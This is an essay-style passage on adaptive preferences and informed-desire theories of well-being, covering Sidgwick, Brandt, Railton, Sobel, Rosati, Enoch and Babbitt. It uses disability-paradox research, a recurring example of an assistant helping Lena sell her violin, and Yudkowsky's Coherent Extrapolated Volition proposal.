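*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind a preference. Suppose a man has always valued independence, by which he meant earning his own living. He loses his job, moves in with his brother and says he likes the arrangement because he values independence, by which he now means that nobody tells him when to get up. He thinks his old value supports his new life, but he is using the same word for a different value. This would explain what is wrong with some adapted preferences without appealing to injustice or health. It wouldn't apply to someone who openly says she used to care about one thing and now cares about another.

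### The same wish before and after

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that an adapted preference can be bad for a person when judged from one point in her life and good for her when judged from another. Her argument concerns transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about most. For example, a girl of eighteen wants to study medicine, but her family pushes her into marriage. Ten years later her life centres on her household, and she would not exchange that life for a medical career. From her standpoint at eighteen, medicine would have served her better, so there is something to regret in her later preference. But she now cares about different things, and a life that satisfies those concerns may be better for her than the one she once wanted.

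How well this works depends on the theory of well-being. A desire theory easily supports the later half, since she now wants the household. The earlier half is harder to support because it depends on which desires the theory counts. If only her desires at eighteen count, the marriage was bad for her, but if the theory adds up satisfaction over her whole life, a long and contented marriage might have been better for her overall, and there may be nothing to regret.

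An objective list theory has the opposite difficulty. If knowledge and achievement are on the list, the theory easily explains why she lost something at eighteen, but her change of heart doesn't make the loss smaller. Terlazzo's conclusion fits better with the version that also requires her to want or enjoy the goods. On that version, she may now get more from friendship and raising her children than from a degree she no longer cares about. On either theory, the argument is much less persuasive about hunger, because a change in what someone cares about doesn't change how much food her body needs.

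### How patients and outsiders rate illness

Philosophers mostly argue about adaptation from individual stories, but medical researchers have measured something similar. People with serious illnesses and disabilities often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect. Researchers call this the disability paradox, after a 1999 article by Albrecht and Devlieger. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* describes their interviews with 153 people with physical disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% reported an excellent or good quality of life.

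That figure has no comparison group, but Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had one in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They compared patients with kidney failure, who depended on a machine to filter their blood, with healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Participants reported their mood on a handheld device for a week, so they didn't have to rely on memory or sum up their lives. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who were asked to predict the patients' mood underestimated how well patients adapt.

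The World Database of Happiness' *Study Riis et al. (2005)* lists only 49 respondents. Asked beforehand about their mood in a typical week, patients averaged 0.78 on a five-step scale and controls averaged 0.67. In the mood reports during the week, controls scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one.

The patients made a forecasting mistake too. According to the British Psychological Society, they predicted that they would be in a much better mood if they had never had kidney disease. Patients know what dialysis is like, but that doesn't mean they know how they would feel without it. Their answers also fit Baber's distinction, since people can be in good spirits while strongly preferring to be well.

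The gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings has two common explanations. One is that patients have lowered their standards, so that "good" means less to them than it does to a healthy person. The other is that outsiders don't know what the condition is like and concentrate on what illness takes away, forgetting the rest of life. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* draws on research suggesting that changes in how people use rating scales can't be the main explanation. But such changes may still matter. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *It must be awful for them*, found that people's ratings of a condition depended partly on how their own health compared with it. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, thought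 it likely that measurement methods produced most of the differences.

Comparing rankings is one way to separate the readings. If patients had lowered their standards equally for every condition, they would rate each one more highly but keep them in the same order. *Are preferences over health states informed?* compares the public's expectations with patients' experience of six health states. The public expected moderate mobility problems to be worse than moderate problems with usual activities, but patients experienced the reverse. This suggests that outsiders are wrong about which problems matter most, though patients could also have adapted more to some problems than to others.

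Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) reported in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* that people with pain rated it as worse than people without pain did. So patients don't always play down their condition, and outsiders can also underestimate how bad a condition is.

The results for colostomies, in which surgeons redirect the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, are harder to explain by outsiders' ignorance. *Misremembering colostomies?* surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had later had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. It used the time trade-off, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to live the rest in good health. Former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did, although they had lived with one themselves. They may have forgotten what it was like, as the title suggests. Or, as Terlazzo's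 argument would allow, they may now judge it by what matters to them as healthy people. The two groups of patients may also have differed to begin with.

Better evidence would come from following the same people from before an illness until after they have adapted or recovered. Researchers could record their mood during daily life and periodically ask them to rate the same written descriptions of other people's lives. If their ratings of the descriptions rose while their own mood stayed low, they would probably have lowered their standards. If their mood recovered and those ratings stayed the same, it would be more likely that outsiders' forecasts were wrong.

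Even then, we couldn't tell from the data whether a new standard was worse than the old one. *Whom should we ask?* reviews arguments about whose ratings to use. One claim it covers is that patients come to base their happiness only on what they think they can achieve. Another is that illness can give people a more insightful idea of health. Breakey's Stoics might have made both claims about the same patient.

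This matters when health services decide what to pay for. *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* warns that officials who rely on patients' higher ratings will underestimate how severe a disease is and undervalue drugs that treat it. It would be perverse to deny people a treatment because they had coped well without it. Breakey's limit helps here, since a patient's contentment can be a good guide to how she is doing without being a good guide to what others should offer her.

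### The danger of not listening

Outsiders who misjudge a disabled person's life can protect their opinion by saying that the person has merely adapted. Any disabled person who disagrees then seems to provide more evidence of adaptation. Begon acknowledges in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives can add to the considerable injustice they already face. She cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who warns that misusing the idea of adaptive preferences can entrench existing biases.

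Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that people can be disrespected even if nobody forces them to do anything. She thinks that respecting people means letting them live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum's approach does, but that people also deserve recognition that their preferences can be valuable when they conflict with an official list of goods. If a government leaves a woman free to live in a strict religious order, but officially regards her wish to do so as a symptom of deprivation, it still treats her with some disrespect.

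Begon replies that the idea of adaptive preferences should be used more carefully. If nobody may question people's contentment, officials can use the lack of complaints to justify ignoring mistreatment. She argues that calling a preference adaptive needn't insult anyone, because adapting is often a rational response to unjust circumstances, and almost everyone has some preferences whose real causes they can't see. She also asks what the preference is supposed to be evidence of, since a person may be a reliable guide to her own well-being but not to what justice requires others to do for her, or the other way round.

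This deals with the insult better than with the silencing, since an official can politely blame a woman's circumstances and still ignore her. Begon's distinction between well-being and justice helps more, because it limits what the official may ignore. Jayamma's calm about her wages doesn't justify paying her less than a man, but that is no reason to disbelieve her when she says how her life is going.

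### Before the assistant lists the violin

Baber would want Lena's assistant to mention the ensemble before doing anything else. Like Vasanti, Lena may be settling for a sale because she thinks what she would prefer isn't available. Breakey would also want her to know about the ensemble, since her adaptation may rest on a mistake about her opportunities. He would also ask whether Lena has stopped wanting to play or has learned from her partner that what she wants doesn't matter, which the assistant can't learn from the advertisement. If she is resigned, the assistant could start by treating her wishes as worth asking about.

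Suppose Lena hears about the ensemble, thinks it over and still wants to sell her violin. Bruckner would say that she now has a good reason to sell, and the assistant should help her write the listing. She may be wrong that she never cared much for music, but she can still know what she wants now. Dorsey would have the assistant consider what she would gain and lose by selling, rather than where the wish came from. On Terlazzo's view, giving up playing may have been an important loss for Lena as she was when she first moved to the town, but keeping the violin might still do very little for her now.

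The dialysis study also gives the assistant a reason to doubt its own forecast. Healthy people wrongly assumed that dialysis patients would be miserable, and the assistant may be making the same mistake about a former violinist living without music. Begon's reply suggests that if the assistant brings up the mockery, it should talk about how Lena's partner treats her. That treatment may be wrong even if she never wants to play again.

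## The view that our good is what we would want if fully informed

Baber defends people's actual preferences, but she counts as a preference whatever people would choose if they had the relevant information. Informed-desire theorists similarly define a person's good as what the person would want under idealization. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, names Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the many philosophers who have held some version of this view, and traces the idea back to Mill's competent judges.

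### Sidgwick's perfect forecast

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that people call good whatever they desire. One problem is that people desire things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that will disagree with them. Sidgwick explains that the drinker foresees the after-effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so they have too little influence on what he wants. People also get what they wanted and find it disappointing. Sidgwick concludes that what we desire is only our apparent good.

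Sidgwick therefore considers defining a person's good as what they would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The forecast must be emotional because someone can know that champagne will disagree with him and still want to drink it. Sidgwick adds that the person must believe the thing is attainable. Sensible people try not to long for perfect health or great wealth when they can't have them, but they don't think any less of these things as a result. To find out whether the grapes would be good for the fox, who does think less of what he can't reach, Sidgwick's definition has us ask what he would want if he thought he could reach them and knew how they would taste.

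Some choices also change what people want. Sidgwick thinks one of the worst effects of some kinds of conduct is that people come to prefer a lesser good to a greater one, and may live until death as "a contented pig". Such a person never regrets anything, so a lack of regret can't prove that he chose well. To avoid this problem, Sidgwick defines a person's future good as what that person would want now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do.

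The full-information view works best for someone whose desires haven't changed yet. If Lena had seen a perfect forecast on the day she moved to her town, she would have seen herself selling her violin years later without regret, and she might have been appalled. But she is deciding today, with desires that those years have already shaped.

Sidgwick thought this definition acceptable but did not fully adopt it. He noted that it relied only on facts about what people want or would want, without any separate judgment of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that people's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. Brandt and Railton prefer to avoid that appeal to reason.

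### Brandt's repeated exposure

Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which people repeatedly call the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. A desire is rational if it would survive this and irrational if it would not. Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991) gives the example of wanting children. The desire would be irrational if it couldn't survive repeated thoughts of dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles, though Hubin adds that there is something to say on the other side.

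Brandt included the repetition because he thought many desires come from conditioning, which a single fact may not undo. Someone once bitten by a dog may dislike all dogs, and someone who grew up poor may feel driven to pile up money. Brandt also wanted the procedure to be free of value judgments, so nobody may tell the person that money isn't worth piling up.

This makes Brandt's test lenient on deep-rooted tastes. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure "would actually diminish it". If the rich man reminds himself of his bank balance every morning for a year and still dislikes luxury, his dislike passes the test.

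Hubin thinks the test also rules out desires that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose he wants tripe for dinner. If he kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from, he might lose his appetite, but that would only show that he is squeamish. He contrasts this with an investor who wants shares in a company that is about to crash. She wants them only to make money, so the facts count against buying them. Hubin is discussing whether it is rational to act on a desire, but the same doubt applies to well-being. The tripe could be good for him even if he would stop wanting it after thinking about it for long enough.

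### From informed wants to informed advice

The simplest informed-desire theory is that people's good is whatever they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how much this requires. Someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so she needs information about the drug and the ability to understand it. To choose between two films, she needs to know how each would affect her, which she may only find out by watching both. She also has to reason properly about all of this.

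Each requirement is sensible, but together they describe someone very unlike the original person. In Shemmer's example, the informed counterpart of an uneducated labourer has learned mathematics and experienced the joy of proving complicated theorems. The counterpart may want to tackle another hard problem, but that has little to do with what would make the labourer's life good.

Railton (1986) mentions an even simpler case in *Moral Realism*. Fully informed people don't want more information, because they already have it all. If our good were whatever our informed selves wanted for themselves, learning more would never be good for us.

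Railton's solution is to have the informed person give advice. His version of the theory comes to this:

> S+ is S with full and vivid information and no errors in reasoning. X is good for S in circumstances C if and only if S+, when considering S's place in C, would want S to want X.

S+, the ideal adviser, knows all the facts about S's body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, knows the laws of nature, and has unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The word "vividly" plays the same role as "emotional" in Sidgwick's forecast, since S+ has to grasp what an experience would be like as well as know that it would happen.

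"Free of reasoning errors" means only that S+ makes no mistakes about how to achieve S+'s ends. S+ needn't be kind or have good taste. Railton therefore accepts that things others find repulsive may be in some people's interest. He would rather call those things morally bad or aesthetically worthless than insist that they could never be good for anyone.

The phrase "would want S to want X" makes S+ an adviser to S. S+ considers what to want if S+ were in S's position, with S's tastes and limited knowledge. The labourer's counterpart may love theorems, but he also knows what it would be like to face one without any training. Likewise, Hubin's fully informed counterpart might never want to eat tripe again, but he could see that Hubin, who isn't going to dwell on where it came from, would enjoy it.

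Shemmer asks why S+, the fully informed version of a person S, should want what is good for S at all. S+ might want things for S for selfish reasons, as people sometimes do for a neighbour, and defining S+ as someone who wants what is good for S would be circular. Railton has at least a partial answer, because S+ imagines being in the position S+ is choosing for.

The formula includes the circumstances C because the same thing can be good for a person in one situation and bad in another. If S+ finds several options equally appealing, they are equally good for S.

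### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's main example is Lonnie, who is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse.

Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows all this. He knows that plenty of clear liquid would soon make Lonnie feel better and even help with the homesickness, and he knows how unappealing Lonnie would find it. Taking everything into account, he would want to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk is bad for him, even though he wants milk rather than clear liquids.

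Railton thinks that facts about Lonnie determine what is good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's preference only reflects those facts. He compares this to radioactive decay, where a perfectly informed observer might think that an event had a one in five chance of happening, but the observer's opinion wouldn't give it that chance. The relevant facts include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, so his good still depends on what he is like.

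Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear liquids. He drinks some and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Both did what they wanted, but Railton explains the difference by how well their wants matched their interests, and Tad's matched better. Tad's belief that they matched couldn't explain it, since Lonnie might be just as confident about the milk.

Railton also thinks that people can learn what is good for them without an adviser. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up and drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and by the next morning he feels much better. After a few more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Because people learn this way, Railton expects them to judge their own interests better than outsiders do in most cases. But he thinks people quite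 often live out their lives without recognizing some of their most fundamental interests, and that cultures can teach people to want things that are bad for them. Learning also requires experience. If Lena kept her violin, she might find out that she still enjoyed playing it, but she is less likely to find out after she sells it.

Lonnie is an easy case because he wanted to feel better all along and was only wrong about how to do it, so we could correct him without imagining Lonnie-Plus. The same is true of Hubin's investor. Cases are harder when information would change what people want for its own sake. Railton mentions an undergraduate who thinks he is suited to be a mathematician, takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer a career in philosophy. Perhaps he only ever wanted a career he would enjoy, but it is at least as natural to say that he came to want something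 new.

### Room for mistakes

Defenders of the theory want to explain how people can be wrong about their own good, either by wanting what is bad for them or by not wanting what is good for them. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. He also imagines having no desire to try pineapple, even though he would love it.

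Objective list theorists can explain such mistakes too. But Railton wanted an account of a person's good that wouldn't be "intolerably alienating", and a list of goods could be alienating if nothing on it could ever matter to the person. S+ starts with S's own desires, which change only in response to the facts. Railton also points out that when people wonder whether something they want is really good for them, they usually worry that they know too little or haven't thought about it properly. They would be reassured to learn that they would still want it if fully informed. If they learned that they wouldn't, they might go on wanting it but would have a reason to hesitate.

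Sobel thinks people are rarely alienated from what they would want if they knew more. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give them new desires.

Enoch objects that if our desires make things good for us, it isn't clear why we should correct them, unless we already know which answers we want. Sobel replies that the point of idealization is to see the option clearly. If the woman wants to marry her sweetheart because she falsely imagines a happy marriage, then in a sense she wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would actually have.

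Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They could do all this without any idea which flavour she would choose. They are trying to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and there is a fact about what each one tastes like that doesn't depend on which is better.

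This is a good reply to the charge of rigging the result, though it may justify less idealization than Railton describes. To see an option clearly, people need to know what it would be like, but they don't obviously need to know every fact about themselves and the world. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis required only perfectly accurate imagination. The reply also works only if such a forecast is possible, which Sobel, Connie Rosati and David Velleman had questioned in earlier work.

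The theory also needs a way to tell which informed desires concern a person's own good. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, imagines that, for moral reasons, he would rather see ten thousand acres of rain forest saved than get an important promotion. The promotion might still be better for him. Sidgwick counts only what people want for themselves, Brandt counts "self-interested" preferences and Railton "nonmoral" ones. Sobel thinks nobody has found a convincing way to separate these from the rest. If Lena were selling her violin to pay her sister's rent, a fully informed Lena might approve of the sale for her sister's sake, but her approval wouldn't show that it was good for Lena.

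### What information could change for Lena

Lena's ideal adviser, Lena-Plus, knows about the ensemble and Lena's chances of getting the paid place, and she remembers exactly what playing used to be like. The theory therefore handles Lena's missing facts well. If Lena is selling the violin only because she lacks these facts, Lena-Plus would probably want her to keep it.

It is less clear what the theory can do if Lena's town and partner have changed her tastes. Lena-Plus begins with Lena's desires, and an indifference that has become part of Lena's character might survive full information, as the rich man's aversion to luxury might. Even if Lena-Plus would love to play, she is advising a woman who may now feel tense whenever she opens the violin case. She might decide that Lena would be better off letting the violin go.

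She might also decide the opposite. Lena may be able to enjoy music again, and Railton counts the ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that S+ considers. Her circumstances also include a partner she could leave. The answer depends on details of Lena's psychology that aren't in her message.

Railton's theory has no way to discount a taste simply because of where it came from. For Enoch, if the mockery by Lena's partner was unjust and shaped her wish to sell in the relevant way, that alone makes the wish less autonomous. For Railton, the mockery matters to her good only through its effects on her and through what Lena-Plus would want after learning about it. Lena-Plus might be angry enough to want to take up the violin again, or she might understand exactly what had happened and still not care about music. Sidgwick's worry about the contented pig returns here, because Railton makes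 a person's good at a given time depend on the facts about that person at that time.

### Asking an AI to do the idealizing

Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton use the fully informed person only to define someone's good, and nobody has to produce such a person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should actually work out what people would want. He wrote it for the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to say what such an AI should be built to do.

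Yudkowsky's simplest example is much like the case of Lonnie's milk. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A hasn't really helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolation" to mean working that out.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to estimate what all of humanity would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, which is why he called the result coherent.

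Knowing more and thinking faster are close to the information and reasoning in Railton's formula, but Yudkowsky also takes account of who people wish they were. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky's approach could help Lena if she wishes that her partner's mockery hadn't changed her, because the AI would take that wish into account. Otherwise, it may help her no more than Railton's formula does.

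Yudkowsky was also not trying to define anyone's well-being. His calculation would count people's wishes for others, so it could include, without adjustment, a preference for the rain forest over a promotion.

To carry out the proposal, the AI would have to compute at least the following:

1. A model of each person's mind, detailed enough to predict how new information or further thought would change what that person wants.
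2. The facts that people are missing, such as which box holds the diamond.
3. What each person would want after learning those facts and thinking for much longer. Yudkowsky mentions a year of thinking and fifty years of growing up.
4. Which of their own desires people would want to change, or would want the AI to leave out.
5. How people would influence one another as they grew up together.
6. How uncertain each prediction is, how far a person's wishes contradict one another, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky calls these spread, muddle and distance.
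7. Where people's extrapolated wishes agree, taking into account how strongly they hold them.
8. Whether people would want the AI to extrapolate their wishes in this way, or to use some other method.

Yudkowsky did not explain how to build such a system, and warned that his ideas were still changing. He noted that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, which could limit how accurate the AI's models of people could be. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to stop rather than guess. He also wanted it to require much stronger evidence to steer people towards something specific than to prevent something they would regret.

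Yudkowsky thought the AI might not need to predict individuals very precisely. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some claim, without being able to predict what any particular person would say. That wouldn't help Lena's assistant much, because it has to predict one woman. Telling her about the ensemble would take only what Yudkowsky calls a short-distance extrapolation, since she would probably see at once why it mattered. Predicting that she would love music again after a year away from her partner takes a much longer one, and she might not believe it if the assistant told her.

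## Objections to the fully informed self

Lena-Plus has to know everything about Lena and her options, grasp all of it vividly, and still resemble Lena closely enough to advise her. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could do this. Others accept that someone could, but doubt that Lena-Plus's preferences would determine what is good for Lena.

### Lives that people can know only by living them

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the full-information approach "unworkable". He later defended idealization against Enoch, and in 2009 he still thought informed-desire theories were the most plausible available. But he admitted that he had not answered every serious criticism of them, including his own.

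A post on the LessWrong forum co-written by crazy88 traces the argument to the claims that people can judge some lives properly only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel gives the example of someone who sets out to try every first kiss she might have had. After one of them, none of the others would be a first kiss.

The adviser might still try, by living the lives one after another and remembering each. But in this serial model, the order can matter. In an invented example, Lena-Plus compares a quiet life in the town with a life on stage and scores each out of ten.

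| Order in which she lives them | Quiet life | Stage life |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet life first | 7 | 5 |
| Stage life first | 4 | 8 |

If the fully informed self starts with the quiet life, she comes to enjoy long evenings and a few close friends, and touring then seems noisy and lonely. If she starts on stage, she gets used to having an audience, and the town then seems dull. She gives opposite advice in the two cases, but it's hard to say that she is better informed in either, because she has lived the same two lives in both.

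Averaging the scores gives the stage 6.5 and the quiet life 5.5. That assumes the two orders deserve equal weight. If the quiet-first order gets twice as much, the two lives tie at 6. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing to both versions of her. If we trust only their rankings, the lives tie again, because the two versions rank them in opposite orders. Requiring that she be fully informed doesn't determine which of these methods we should use.

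The amnesia model avoids the order effect by having the adviser forget each life before she starts the next. After the last one, all her memories return. In the example, she would live each life as if it came first, so she would give the quiet life 7 and the stage 8. But her tastes would differ between the two lives, and she would still have to compare the scores once her memories returned. Sobel worries that suddenly remembering a quiet life may be very unlike living one, especially for someone whose outlook all those other memories have changed, and that the process might drive her mad. A defender could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and a co-author point out that anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for her might go mad.

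Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by thinking about character. Norlin (1995), in a review with the same title as Rosati's article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Someone who picks liquorice ice cream over peach keeps her existing tastes, but someone choosing between these two lives is deciding whether to develop her sympathies or stifle them. A person normally needs a certain character to appreciate either life fully, so an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but doesn't prove that she is impossible.

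Sobel has since become more hopeful. Bramble's *From Valuing to Value*, a review of Sobel's 2016 book of the same title, describes two ideas from a new postscript to the 1994 paper. First, the adviser might compare possible futures two at a time, without holding all of them in mind. Second, we might not need to compare lives at all. We could measure how good a life is for the person living it by the share of her preferences it satisfies, such as 74%.

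Bramble doubts both ideas, and he seems to be right. Lena-Plus compared only two lives, and the order still reversed her verdict. The percentage runs into the problem of adaptation again, since Lena's quiet life might score very highly because she has stopped wanting whatever the town can't provide. Bramble also asks how a person's preferences about her own life can be well informed if she knows little about the other lives she might have led.

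A defender could accept that neither of Lena's two lives is better for her than the other, which may sometimes be true. The defender would then have to give up the hope that an ideal adviser could rank every life, but I don't see how the theory could justify that hope anyway. Sobel's objection is much weaker for small choices. Lonnie can find out that milk will make him ill without living another life. Selling a violin is somewhere in between. Lena would qualify as one of Mill's competent judges because she has lived both with and without music, but she has done so in only one order.

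### Advice from someone who has changed too much

Even if Lena-Plus is possible, Lena may not care what Lena-Plus wants. Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Norlin discusses the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self has to empathize with the friends to grasp how much this hurts them, and may then want her to be kinder. But if the woman has no empathy, she may be as unmoved as a chocolate-hater who learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order a chocolate pie.

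Railton's theory can handle the pie example, because the adviser takes the person's dislike of chocolate into account. The example of the tactless friend is harder, because her adviser has acquired a new concern for other people, and it is unclear whether that concern should count.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the theory by pointing out that people's ideals are already part of what motivates them. If the tactless woman wants to be a good friend, then learning that she is hurting people gives her a reason of her own to stop, even if she can't feel their hurt. This is a good reply, but if she has no such ideal, the theory may have to concede that kindness wouldn't be good for her. Railton could probably accept that, since he already allows that repulsive things may be in some people's interest.

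Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed could change someone's character for the worse. Beaulieu answers that the changes would be beneficial. But the theory is meant to tell us what benefits a person, so we can't use an independent idea of benefit to choose the adviser. If "beneficial" only means that the adviser knows more and reasons better, she might still have become callous.

Shemmer describes a case where the adviser does nothing wrong, yet her advice seems to give the actual person no reason to follow it. Suppose that Lena-Plus, after learning everything, converts to a religion. Her information makes the conversion reasonable but doesn't require it. She would now like Lena to convert too, but it would be odd for Lena to do so just because she heard this. Shemmer suggests limiting the adviser to advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. Lena might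 not follow the reasoning herself, but someone she has good reason to trust must be able to see why the advice makes sense. The advice that Lonnie drink clear liquids would easily meet this condition. The limit is sensible, though it relies on a standard of reasonable advice that doesn't come from anyone's desires.

A fully informed person might also look down on the life of the ordinary self she is advising. Sobel imagines that she might see it as we would see our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. She would be judging that life by how far it falls short of her own, even though it might be a good life. Railton's instruction to imagine being in her ordinary self's place is meant to prevent this, but whether it would work depends on the psychology of a fully informed person, which nobody has been able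 to observe.

Rosati doesn't insist that the adviser be the same person in the ordinary sense. Shemmer reports that she thinks we could accept the adviser's authority if the informed point of view addresses the concerns that led us to look for it. If Lena wonders whether she will regret selling the violin, an adviser who knows the answer is useful to her, however strange the adviser has become. But if the adviser tells her to take up mathematics, Lena can fairly reply that she never asked about that. So Rosati's objection allows for ideal advisers but shows that they can't speak with equal authority on everything.

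### The same facts, described differently

Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton all wanted the information to be vivid. In 1988, David Velleman objected to Brandt's version because people can represent the same facts in many ways, and what they want can depend on which way they use.

Hubin could picture tripe as a cow's stomach or as a finished dish with onions and fresh bread. Both pictures are accurate, and he can make both as vivid as he likes, but the first puts him off and the second makes him hungry. Similarly, Lena could think of the paid place in the ensemble as the applause at the end of a concert or as a cold bus ride to rehearsal every Tuesday in winter.

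Even if the adviser used every representation, she would still have to take them in some order and give each some weight, and different choices could lead her to want different things. A better reply borrows from Sobel's answer to Enoch. If the point of idealizing is to know what an option would be like, the best representation is the one that matches the experience. Hubin would be eating the tripe and not cleaning it, so he should picture the dinner. Lena should picture the applause and the bus rides in roughly the proportions in which she would get them.

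This reply works well for choices that matter because of how they would feel. But people also want things they will never experience. For example, a man may want his grandchildren to thrive after his death. He can picture their faces or think of them as names in a will, and the two may move him differently. If the theory counts such wants as part of his good, Velleman's objection still applies to them.

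### Enoch's watch

Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a different objection, which would apply even if the adviser's preferences were perfectly clear. Sobel quotes his comparison with a watch. People who want to know the time have good reason to check that their watch has fresh batteries, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right, and new batteries wouldn't make it more accurate.

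Enoch thinks informed-desire theorists face a problem however they treat desires. If Lena's desires are like an ordinary watch, which can show the wrong time, it makes sense to correct them, but then her good doesn't depend on them and the theorists have given up their own view. If her desires are like the watch that sets the time, there is nothing to correct. A theorist could answer that idealized desires give more plausible results. Enoch replies that people could invent any number of theories to fit the results they want, so this one needs other support.

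People ordinarily talk as if value were there to be discovered. Enoch concedes that his objection doesn't defeat a theory that proposes to revise this way of thinking while keeping what is useful in it. Sobel points out that this is a large exception, since Brandt and Railton both offered their theories in that spirit.

Sobel's main answer, illustrated by the high school sweetheart example, is that people who misunderstand an option don't quite want the option itself. He also finds the charge of rigging implausible, because a common complaint about fully informed advisers is that nobody can find out what they would want, which makes them a poor choice for anyone trying to get a particular answer. He rejects Enoch's claim that desire theorists should start with actual desires because only these belong to the person as she is. People feel alienated from some of their actual desires, such as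 an addict's craving.

I find this convincing as a reason to correct some desires, but it depends heavily on the forecast. Sobel says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't promise an accurate view of the options, and he argued in 1994 that nobody could have such a view of every life. Together, his two papers support correcting people's desires about things they could come to see clearly, like a marriage to a particular man or the taste of pineapple, but they don't support an adviser who surveys everything. Dorsey thinks both sides have missed how different the roles of idealization can be. Giving someone an accurate picture of an option isn't the same as making her more rational, and a reason for doing one may not be a reason for doing the other.

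### Damage that facts may not repair

The feminist philosopher Susan Babbitt objects that oppression can damage a person's sense of her own worth, and that full information may not undo this. A woman who grew up believing that she matters less than her husband could learn everything about nutrition, wages and the law, and how much happier other women are, and still think that lives like theirs are not for her. She makes no mistake in reasoning from what she cares about. Brandt's procedure could easily leave her unchanged, since an attitude this deep may survive any number of repetitions.

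One reply is that she does lack some information, because she doesn't know what it is like to respect herself. Railton's adviser would know this vividly. But it may not be possible to learn it without changing, and Babbitt thinks people often need transforming experiences before they can see their interests properly. If the adviser has been through such a change, Rosati's question comes up again, since the actual woman may see no reason to listen to her. (Terlazzo would add that what is good for the changed woman may not be good for the woman she was before.)

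Another reply is that "I matter less than he does" is false, so full information would correct it. This seems right to me, but it creates a problem for informed-desire theorists. Brandt wanted to define what is good for people without making value judgments, and how much a person matters is not the sort of fact he had in mind. Anyone who adds it to the adviser's information relies on a standard of value that doesn't depend on desires. So I think Babbitt's objection succeeds against versions of the theory that try to do without such standards.

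Lena may need both kinds of help. If her partner has convinced her that she plays badly, a recording and an honest teacher could correct that belief. If he has convinced her that her pleasures aren't worth anyone's time, it's much less clear what information would change her mind.

### Many idealized selves

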